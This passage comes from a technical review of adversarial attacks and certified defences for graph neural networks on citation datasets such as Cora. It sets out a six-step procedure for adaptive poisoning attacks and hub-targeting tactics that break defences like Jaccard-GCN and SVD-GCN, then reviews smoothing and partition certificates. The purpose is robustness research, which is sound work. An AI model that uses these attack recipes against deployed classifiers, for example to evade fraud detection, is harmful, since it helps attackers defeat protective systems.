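The same filter makes ordinary attacks ineffective. They waste their budget on edges that the approximation removes, and the gradients through the approximation are too unstable to guide a search. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore estimated how much of each possible edge would survive the filter. If P is the matrix that projects onto the retained patterns, the estimate for an edge between nodes i and j is

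W_ij = (P_ii + P_jj) / 2.

An edge between nodes with values of 0.9 and 0.7 gets a weight of 0.8 and would mostly survive, while an edge between nodes with values of 0.05 and 0.03 gets a weight of 0.04 and would almost disappear. The attack multiplied the effect of each possible change by this weight and searched for the most harmful changes. The final test used the complete, unmodified defence.

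The attack mostly chose edges at nodes with many neighbours, which dominate the strongest patterns. It reduced accuracy to 24% with 2.5% of the edges poisoned, and to 9% in an evasion test with a 5% budget. On Cora, a model that assigned every paper to the largest class would score about 30%.

A random test would probably have missed this weakness. Hubs are a small minority of nodes, so uniform insertion rarely picks them, and the filter would remove many of the added edges. Jaccard-GCN has a similar weakness. Two random Cora papers with 18 words each share 0.23 words on average. If all words were equally common, about 80% of random false edges would join papers with no word in common, and the filter would catch them. (Some words are more common than others, so the true share is lower.) An attacker can choose from the remaining 20%, which leaves more than 400 papers on other topics for each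 target.

Breaking Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour of work and SVD-GCN about three days.

### Designing an adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues turned their experience into a six-step procedure:

1. Work out how the defence operates, for example whether it filters edges, adds a term to the training loss or changes the architecture.
2. Look for obvious weaknesses with cheap tests. These include graphs that harmed a similar model and, for single nodes, trying every possible edge change in turn.
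3. Run a gradient attack on the defended model itself. For poisoning, use gradients that pass through training.
4. Replace any component that blocks or destabilises the gradients, but only during the search. Measure the final accuracy with the defence intact.
5. Choose a loss that rewards new errors instead of making existing errors worse.
6. Tune the attack. Metattack, for example, was usually weaker when its surrogate trained with the popular Adam optimiser than with plain gradient descent.

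For DoT, the fourth step would probably need the most care. DoT sets small framelet coefficients to zero, and a coefficient well below the threshold has a gradient of zero. The gradient would therefore indicate no effect from an edge that shifts the coefficient slightly, even if several such edges together would push it over the threshold. An attacker could replace the threshold with a smooth curve during the search. The attacker could also place the false edges at hubs, where DoT's degree weights may leave it most exposed.

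Mujkanovic and colleagues also published the damaged graphs from their strongest attacks. Anyone with a new defence can train it on these graphs as a convenient first check, without writing an attack. If the defence loses its advantage over a GCN on even one graph, it is not robust in the worst case.

Passing the check proves much less than failing it, because in 15 of 16 comparisons, the most harmful graph for a model was the one designed for it. SVD-GCN, for example, would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs designed for it.

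### A cheap heuristic against optimised attacks

Ngo and colleagues tested whether optimised attacks are as strong as the papers that introduced them suggest. Their benchmark required 453,461 training runs, most of them to tune the models and 98,960 to measure the effects of attacks. Each attack targeted a single node, with a budget of one to five edges.

They added a simple baseline called L¹D-RND, which uses no model and no gradients. It randomly chooses whether to add or remove an edge at the target node. To add one, it samples nodes at random and connects the target to the one with the most neighbours. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbours and removes the edge to the one with the largest feature values in and around it. On Cora, attacking 50 nodes with one edge each took 0.17 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds for Nettack and 159 for PR-BCD, a version of PGD that saves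 memory by considering only some of the node pairs at a time.

The next table gives the share of target nodes misclassified after poisoning with a budget of one edge.

| Graph and model | L¹D-RND | Nettack | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 15.5% | 33.5% | 32.8% |
| Cora, GNNGuard | 6.9% | 7.5% | 8.9% |
| Pubmed, GCN | 9.7% | 34.1% | 29.6% |
| Pubmed, GNNGuard | 6.5% | 4.4% | 5.6% |

Optimisation clearly helps against an undefended GCN, but most of its advantage disappears against GNNGuard, where the heuristic did the most harm on Pubmed. Across three defended models, three citation graphs and five budgets, the heuristic caused the highest misclassification rate in 18 of the 45 poisoning settings.

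Ngo and colleagues conclude that every evaluation should include simple baselines, and that some sophisticated attacks offer less than their papers claim. The results also fit the argument for adaptive attacks. Nettack and PR-BCD chose their edges using an undefended surrogate, and those may be the edges GNNGuard ignores. If a heuristic can match these transferred attacks, they were weak tests of the defence.

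In one comparison, Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD both with a fixed surrogate and directly on the defended models, and they describe the differences as "marginal". This seems to count against adaptive attacks and is hard to reconcile with a 40% loss of robustness, but the two experiments tested different things. Ngo and colleagues adapted a single attack, with about 1,500 training runs for the comparison. Mujkanovic and colleagues rebuilt several attacks around each defence, repaired the gradients and kept the strongest result. Running a standard attack on the defended model is only the third of their six steps, and it can fail if the defence blocks the gradients.

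The two studies also report different results for well-connected nodes, because their attack budgets differ. Ngo and colleagues found these nodes very hard to attack. Their three strongest evasion attacks on undefended models misclassified 88% of Cora targets with one neighbour but only 6% of those with 14. Mujkanovic and colleagues, who made the budget proportional to the number of neighbours, found no such difference. One false edge makes up half the neighbourhood of a paper that had one neighbour, but only a fifteenth for a paper that had 14.

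A low misclassification rate can also have a trivial cause. On Chameleon, where neighbours usually belong to different classes, GNNGuard's misclassification rate was exactly zero under every attack because it had deleted all the edges.

### Graph networks with features from language models

Better text features might make a graph network less dependent on its edges. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) tested this by replacing word indicators with features from eight language-model methods. They combined each method with three graph networks and trained the resulting 24 models on poisoned graphs.

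The table shows a GCN's accuracy on Cora with the original word indicators and with two of the language-model methods. E5-Large turns text into vectors, and TAPE adds GPT-3.5 explanations to the text before encoding it. The clean accuracies are calculated from the relative losses in the paper.

| Features | Clean graph | Metattack, 20% of edges | DICE, 40% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word indicators | 81.0% | 74.6% | 68.6% |
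| TAPE | 81.7% | 78.0% | 70.8% |
| E5-Large | 84.4% | 80.6% | 76.3% |

With E5-Large, the GCN lost 3.8 points under Metattack instead of 6.4. The gain was larger on Pubmed, where TAPE kept 84.9% under the same attack, compared with 74.1% for the original features. But features from another language model, ModernBERT, left the GCN at 72.4% on Cora, below the original word indicators.

DICE looks stronger than Metattack in this table only because it had twice the budget. Ma and colleagues let it change more edges since it usually does little harm.

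The language models' training data may have included Cora and its labels. Ma and colleagues therefore also tested a graph made from a sample of papers from 2023 or later. Under Metattack, they found that a GCN on this graph had 71.3% accuracy with TAPE and 51.0% with the older features. They also deliberately included test papers when fine-tuning E5-Large. This raised accuracy, but the relative loss under attack stayed about the same, so leaked labels probably don't explain most of the robustness.

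Poisoned text did less damage than poisoned edges. The largest relative loss for the original features was about 8% under the most harmful text attack and 15% under Metattack. However, this doesn't show that text is inherently safer, because the text attacks altered only the papers in the training set, a tenth of each graph, while Metattack could change edges anywhere.

All of these attacks were grey-box, and none used the features of the language model it was meant to harm. The results show that richer text helps against an attacker who doesn't know about it. An adaptive test would compute the attack with the E5-Large features. An MLP trained on those features would also be a useful control.

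### Is one fixed damaged graph a fair test?

Many studies, including the one by Peng and Xu, damage a graph once and train every model on it, so that all models face the same problem and anyone can repeat the test. This approach also avoids a difficulty with adaptive attacks, whose strength depends on the skill and effort of whoever designs them. If someone spends three days designing an attack on one defence and half an hour on another, the comparison may reflect the difference in effort.

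This argument is sound for random noise, provided there are several noise draws. The noise doesn't depend on any model, so it favours none. Metattack, however, alters edges to harm a GCN, so using the same damaged graph for every model puts the GCN and models like it at a disadvantage. A defence can then beat the GCN merely because it works differently from a GCN.

Ngo and colleagues leave fully adaptive attacks out of their study because, in practice, attackers and defenders don't know each other's models. Ma and colleagues similarly argue that papers, citations and topics are public, but a company's model usually isn't. On this view, a transfer attack is more realistic than an attack with complete knowledge.

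Mujkanovic and colleagues agree that a real attacker is unlikely to know everything, but they argue for adaptive attacks because these show more about a model's robustness. A transfer attack tests only changes that harm some other model, so surviving it is little evidence that a model can withstand the other changes the budget allows. An adaptive attack searches for changes that harm the model being tested, and therefore gives a tighter upper limit on its worst-case accuracy, though how tight depends on how good the search is.

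These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different conditions. Tests with random noise estimate accuracy when errors are accidental. Transfer attacks estimate accuracy against an attacker who has the data but doesn't know the defence. Adaptive attacks look for the lowest accuracy that any change within the budget could cause.

The right test therefore depends on where the errors come from. In the Covid example of Zhou and colleagues, patients conceal their movements for their own reasons, and nobody coordinates the errors to defeat a classifier. Adaptive attacks would be a poor way to estimate accuracy there, and choosing a defence for its worst-case accuracy could lower accuracy under ordinary errors. A seller who creates false links to escape fraud detection, however, has a reason to study the model. Transfer attacks are a reasonable test while the defence stays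 secret, but the accuracy they measure may no longer hold once the seller learns how the defence works.

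## From accuracy under noise to a guarantee

An attack can only set an upper limit on a model's robustness. MetaDist reduced a GCN's accuracy to 67.2% by changing 5% of Cora's edges, so the GCN's worst-case accuracy at that budget is at most 67.2%. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters a particular prediction. If 60% of the test nodes have correct, certified predictions, accuracy can't fall below 60% under any attack within the budget, including attacks not yet invented. In *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) describe attacks as giving an upper bound on robustness and certificates as giving a lower bound.

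Average accuracy under random noise is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because an attacker could have chosen any of the noisy graphs. The bound is very high, since random noise seldom makes the most harmful edge changes. Average accuracy gives no useful lower bound, because a harmful set of changes may exist even if many random ones did no harm. Random noise can, however, yield a proof of robustness when it is made part of the classifier.

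### Majority votes over noisy graphs

Randomised smoothing makes many noisy copies of a graph, runs the same trained model on each copy and gives each node the class predicted most often. The trained model is called the base classifier, and the whole procedure is called the smoothed classifier. Bojchevski and colleagues generate the copies with their two-rate noise, which deletes edges with probability p₋ and inserts them with probability p₊.

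Two graphs that differ in only a few edges produce many of the same noisy copies, so the votes on one graph limit the votes on the other. The argument is simplest when the noise only deletes edges. Suppose it deletes each edge with probability 0.8, and the model labels a certain paper "neural networks" in 90% of the noisy copies of Cora.

An attacker now adds two false edges. The noise deletes both of them in 0.8² = 64% of the copies. Those copies follow the same distribution as copies of the original graph, so the model predicts neural networks in 90% of them. Even if it predicts another topic in every copy that keeps a false edge, neural networks still gets at least 0.64 × 90% = 57.6% of the votes. With three false edges, the minimum drops to 46.1%, which is less than half, so the guarantee no longer holds.

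The attacker may instead delete two true edges. Both edges are missing from 64% of the copies of the original graph, and these copies look exactly like copies of the attacked graph. Only 10% of all copies of the original graph led to another topic. If all of those are among the 64%, they make up 15.6% of that group, so the topic "neural networks" keeps at least 84.4% of the votes.

For a vote share s, with a edges inserted and d deleted, the same reasoning gives a minimum vote share of

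p₋^a · (1 − (1 − s) / p₋^d),

and the prediction is safe as long as this exceeds one half. The table shows the largest safe number of changes of each kind at p₋ = 0.8, if the attacker makes no changes of the other kind.

| Vote share on the observed graph | Insertions | Deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 3 | 17 |

Insertions are harder to certify because the votes on the original graph contain no information about copies with a false edge. The votes therefore apply only when the noise removes every false edge. With four false edges, this happens less than half the time, so even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee.

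When the noise also inserts edges, Bojchevski and colleagues count how many of the edges that differ between the original and attacked graphs the noise has flipped, and group the possible noisy graphs by that number. The probability of getting a noisy graph from the original, divided by the probability of getting it from the attacked graph, is the same for every noisy graph in a group. The proof then assumes the worst possible base classifier, which predicts the winning class only on the noisy graphs whose probability the attack reduces by the largest factor. There are a + d + 1 groups whatever the size of the graph, so the calculation is fast.

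The true vote share has to be estimated from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 copies agree, the true share could be as low as about 87% at a confidence level of 99%, so the guarantee covers six deletions instead of seven. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million copies, and certifying all test nodes of Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes.

### Certified radii on citation graphs

The certified radius is the largest number of changes that a certificate covers. Bojchevski and colleagues calculated this radius for changes to the word indicators of Cora-ML, with a GCN as the base classifier. The table gives the average radius over nodes.

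| Noise added to the words | Deletions | Insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Flip every entry with probability 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Delete 60%, insert 1% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| Delete 80%, insert 1% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| Delete 80%, insert none | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Separate rates clearly help, but the radii are still small. Each radius applies to the total number of changes across the dataset, so a radius of 12.65 covers about a dozen missing words out of roughly 142,000.

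Robustness is harder to certify against changes to edges than against changes to words. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) applied the same method to edge changes. The radii below are averages over correctly classified nodes, and the accuracies are for the base classifiers on clean data.

| Graph and model | Insertions | Deletions | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, GCN | 0.25 | 5.37 | 82.3% |
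| Cora-ML, Jaccard-GCN | 0.02 | 5.43 | 77.5% |
| Cora-ML, SVD-GCN | 0.11 | 3.14 | 77.2% |
| Cora-ML, Soft Medoid | 0.89 | 6.31 | 77.0% |
| Citeseer, GCN | 0.16 | 5.48 | 71.0% |
| Citeseer, Soft Medoid | 0.89 | 6.32 | 70.2% |

A radius is a whole number, so an average of 0.25 means at most a quarter of the correctly classified papers have a guarantee against even one false edge. Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN, two of the defences that adaptive attacks broke, have even smaller insertion radii than the undefended GCN.

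The Soft Medoid, the paper's own proposal, gives less weight to neighbours whose features lie far from those of the others. It first links each node to more of the nodes around it, because an outlier is hard to identify among two or three neighbours. The version in the table has a larger radius but loses about five points of clean accuracy on Cora-ML. A successor, Soft-Median-GDC, avoided this loss in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021), and was one of the two defences that kept some advantage under adaptive attack. Its average insertion radius on Cora-ML, with misclassified nodes counted as zero, was 0.66, compared with 0.21 for a GCN, and its clean accuracy was one point higher.

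These guarantees apply only to the smoothed classifier, so someone who certifies the vote and then deploys the base model alone has none. More noise generally means larger radii and lower accuracy, though noise on words lowers accuracy less than noise on edges. In experiments by Bojchevski and colleagues, clean accuracy differed by at most two points between feature noise settings but fell steadily as edge noise increased.

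### Why a random poisoning test provides no certificate

This form of smoothing covers only evasion, because every copy goes through the same trained model. A poisoning test retrains the model, but each noise draw produces one damaged graph and one trained model, and so provides only one vote.

In principle, the argument extends to poisoning, because it holds for any function of the graph, including "train a GCN on this graph, then classify the paper". Each vote would come from a model trained on its own noisy copy of the dataset. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) certifies models this way against attackers who add new nodes to the training graph. Its noise deletes whole nodes as well as edges.

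The noise in the 2021 experiment is poorly suited to certifying predictions. Deleting each edge of Cora with probability 12.5% and adding each missing edge with probability 0.0186% reproduces the experiment's average counts. Under this noise, a false edge inserted by an attacker survives in 87.5% of the copies of the attacked graph but almost never appears in copies of the original, so the two sets of copies barely overlap. Certifying a prediction against that one edge therefore requires a vote share above 99.989%. To establish such a share with 99% confidence, an experimenter would have to train more than 43,000 models, and all of them would have to agree. At two seconds per model, the training would take about a day.

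A guarantee against one deleted edge is easier to obtain. It requires a vote share above about 93.75%, which 72 unanimous models would be enough to establish. Ten unanimous models, one for each of ten noise draws, establish only that the share is at least 63%.

The guarantee from Gaussian noise also covers only changes far smaller than the noise itself. For noise of standard deviation σ and a vote share s, it covers any change to the features whose total Euclidean length is below σ · Φ⁻¹(s), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and s = 90%, that limit is 0.32. The noise that Zhou and colleagues added to Wiki-CS has a length of about 4.3 for a single article and 468 for the whole feature matrix, nearly 1,500 times the limit.

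### Partitioning the edges

A guarantee can also cover training if each poisoned item can affect only one of many models. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) introduced this idea for images. It splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each part and combines their predictions by vote. On one image dataset, the predictions for at least half of the test images stayed the same under any 500 insertions or deletions of training images.

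Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, adapted the method to graphs under the name PGNNCert. Its edge-based version works as follows:

1. Feed the identifiers of an edge's two nodes into a hash function, a fixed rule that returns a large, random-looking number. Divide the number by S and use the remainder to assign the edge to one of S groups.
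2. Build S graphs. Each has all the nodes, features and training labels, but only the edges of one group.
3. Train a separate model on each graph.
4. Classify each test node by majority vote, with every model using its own group's edges.

The experimenter needs a hash function because an edge's group must not depend on any other edge. If the experimenter cut a sorted list of edges into S pieces, one insertion near the top would shift edges across every boundary and change all the models. With hashing, inserting or deleting one edge changes only one group and therefore at most one vote. Training must also be reproducible, so that an unchanged group always gives the same model.

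If the leading class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, each changed edge can move at most one vote from the first to the second and so narrow the gap by two. The prediction therefore withstands any

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

edge changes, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Suppose 60 models split 48 to 9, with three votes for other classes. After 19 changes the count is at worst 29 to 28, and the leader still wins. After 20 it could be 28 to 29. Unlike smoothing, this involves no sampling, so the guarantee holds with certainty.

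The proof also applies when the training graph already contains errors. If there are at most 19, training on that graph gives the same prediction for this node as training on the correct graph would, even if nobody knows where the errors are. The prediction may still be wrong, but correcting the errors wouldn't change it.

With 50 groups, the method can certify at most 25 edge changes. A second version sends all of a node's outgoing links to one group, so an injected node affects only one model, however many links it has. In this version, an undirected edge counts as two links and can affect two models. Li, Pang and colleagues report that this version, with 60 groups, has a certified accuracy of 58.8% on Cora-ML at a budget of 25, but under their theorem that budget covers only 12 edges. Its clean accuracy was 67.5%, so its worst-case accuracy within the budget lies between the two figures.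 Metattack lowered accuracy only to 66.1% with 40 changes, but it doesn't adapt to the voting.

Each group has very few edges. Cora-ML has 7,981 edges, so each of 60 groups gets about 133 for 2,810 papers. Most papers therefore have no neighbours, which leaves the models little information beyond the text. An MLP has a perfect certificate against edge changes because it ignores edges, so an edge certificate with a lower certified accuracy than the MLP's is worthless in practice. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, reran PGNNCert on its original data splits and found that its certified accuracy was below the MLP's on every dataset they tried.

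### Filling in the missing edges

Gosch, Chen and colleagues tried to solve this sparsity problem with a method called ST-GPA. They used 800 groups, which left about ten real edges of Cora-ML in each. Within each group, they trained a first network on these few edges, the text and all the training labels. They then added links, called pseudo-edges, between the pairs of papers that this network most confidently placed in the same class, and trained a second network on the enlarged graph. The second networks then voted. The pseudo-edges depend only on data within the group, so a poisoned edge still affects at most one vote.

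The same approach covers false training labels. It splits the labels into 80 groups, about ten labels each on Cora-ML, and uses predicted labels in place of those missing from each group. Clean accuracy was around 40% with simple partitioning, and adding the predicted labels raised it to between 70% and 80%.

Simple partitioning of the edges in Cora-ML became less accurate than the MLP beyond about 30 groups. With pseudo-edges, the 800-group vote did better than the MLP. Gosch, Chen and colleagues describe clean accuracies of 70% to 80% as typical of their method. The clean accuracies of models trained without partitioning show that the room for improvement is limited.

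| Graph | MLP | GCN |
|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% |
| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% |
| Citeseer | 70.4% | 67.5% |
| Pubmed | 73.1% | 83.7% |

On Citeseer, the MLP outperformed the GCN even before any attack. These models trained on 30% of the labels, far more than the usual split provides, and the extra labels strengthen the MLP, the text-only baseline.

The pseudo-edges also make it unclear what the certificate protects. In most of the experiments, the method could add up to 20 times as many pseudo-edges as the original graph has edges. On Cora-ML, that would be about 160,000 pseudo-edges alongside ten real ones, so the second network would learn almost entirely from connections inferred from the text. A stricter baseline than the MLP would run the same procedure with no real edges, which would make it immune to edge poisoning at any budget. If this baseline matched the 800-group vote,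 neither the real citations nor the certificate would be contributing anything.

The method also assumes that linked papers usually share a class. On synthetic graphs, it began to help at about 60% homophily and worked well when homophily was above 70%. Cora's homophily would be about 73% after the 2021 noise, which is still in the range where the method worked well, but twice as much noise would lower it to about 65%, not far above the minimum.

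Nobody knows how close these certificates are to the true worst case. Gosch, Chen and colleagues computed a Meta-PGD attack on a single GCN and found it hardly affected the vote. An adaptive attack would have to account for the partitioning and hundreds of separate training runs, and the researchers know of no established way to do that.

### Certified budgets and 25% noise

The certified budgets are much smaller than the amount of noise in the random tests.

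| Test or certificate | What it covers | Edge changes | Share of the graph's edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 noise on Cora | Random poisoning, no guarantee | 1,358 | 25% |
| Smoothed GCN on Cora-ML, average | Any evasion attack | 0.25 insertions or 5.4 deletions | 0.003% or 0.07% |
| PGNNCert on Cora-ML, 50 groups | Any poisoning of edges | at most 25 | 0.3% |
| ST-GPA on Cora-ML, 800 groups | Any poisoning of edges | at most 400 | 5% |

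The last two figures are limits that only a unanimous vote could reach, and certified accuracy drops towards zero as the budget approaches them. A certificate for 25 changes covers every possible choice of 25 edges, whereas the random test measures what usually happens with 1,358 random changes.

Using more groups can't close the gap without leaving each model almost no graph structure to learn from. A vote among k models can certify at most k/2 changes, so a partition certificate that covers changes to 25% of the edges needs at least half as many groups as the graph has edges. Each group then has at most two real edges on average, whatever the size of the graph.

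Knowing that the damage was random doesn't help much either. If 1,358 random changes fall on 800 groups, they reach about 650 of them. The proof has to treat the votes of all the models trained on those groups as lost, although most of the models would probably give the same answer if one edge were added or removed.

Computing time grows with the number of groups. ST-GPA took about 2.0 seconds per group on Cora and 19.3 on Wiki-CS, with as many pseudo-edges as original edges. At those rates, 800 groups take 27 minutes on Cora and more than four hours on Wiki-CS. A 25% budget would need 2,716 groups on Cora, which would take an hour and a half, and about 108,000 on Wiki-CS, which would take 24 days. Gosch, Chen and colleagues certify Wiki-CS only against false labels, because the edge method scales poorly to dense graphs.

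None of these poisoning certificates covers the feature changes in the 2021 noise. Li, Pang and colleagues say theirs also holds for changed features, but Gosch, Chen and colleagues object that in node classification every group contains every node. A labelled paper with false words can therefore corrupt all the models at once. ST-GPA assumes clean features and uses them to assign edges to groups, so a changed word could move a paper's edges from one group to another. Certificates against poisoned features exist, but only for idealised networks of infinite width.
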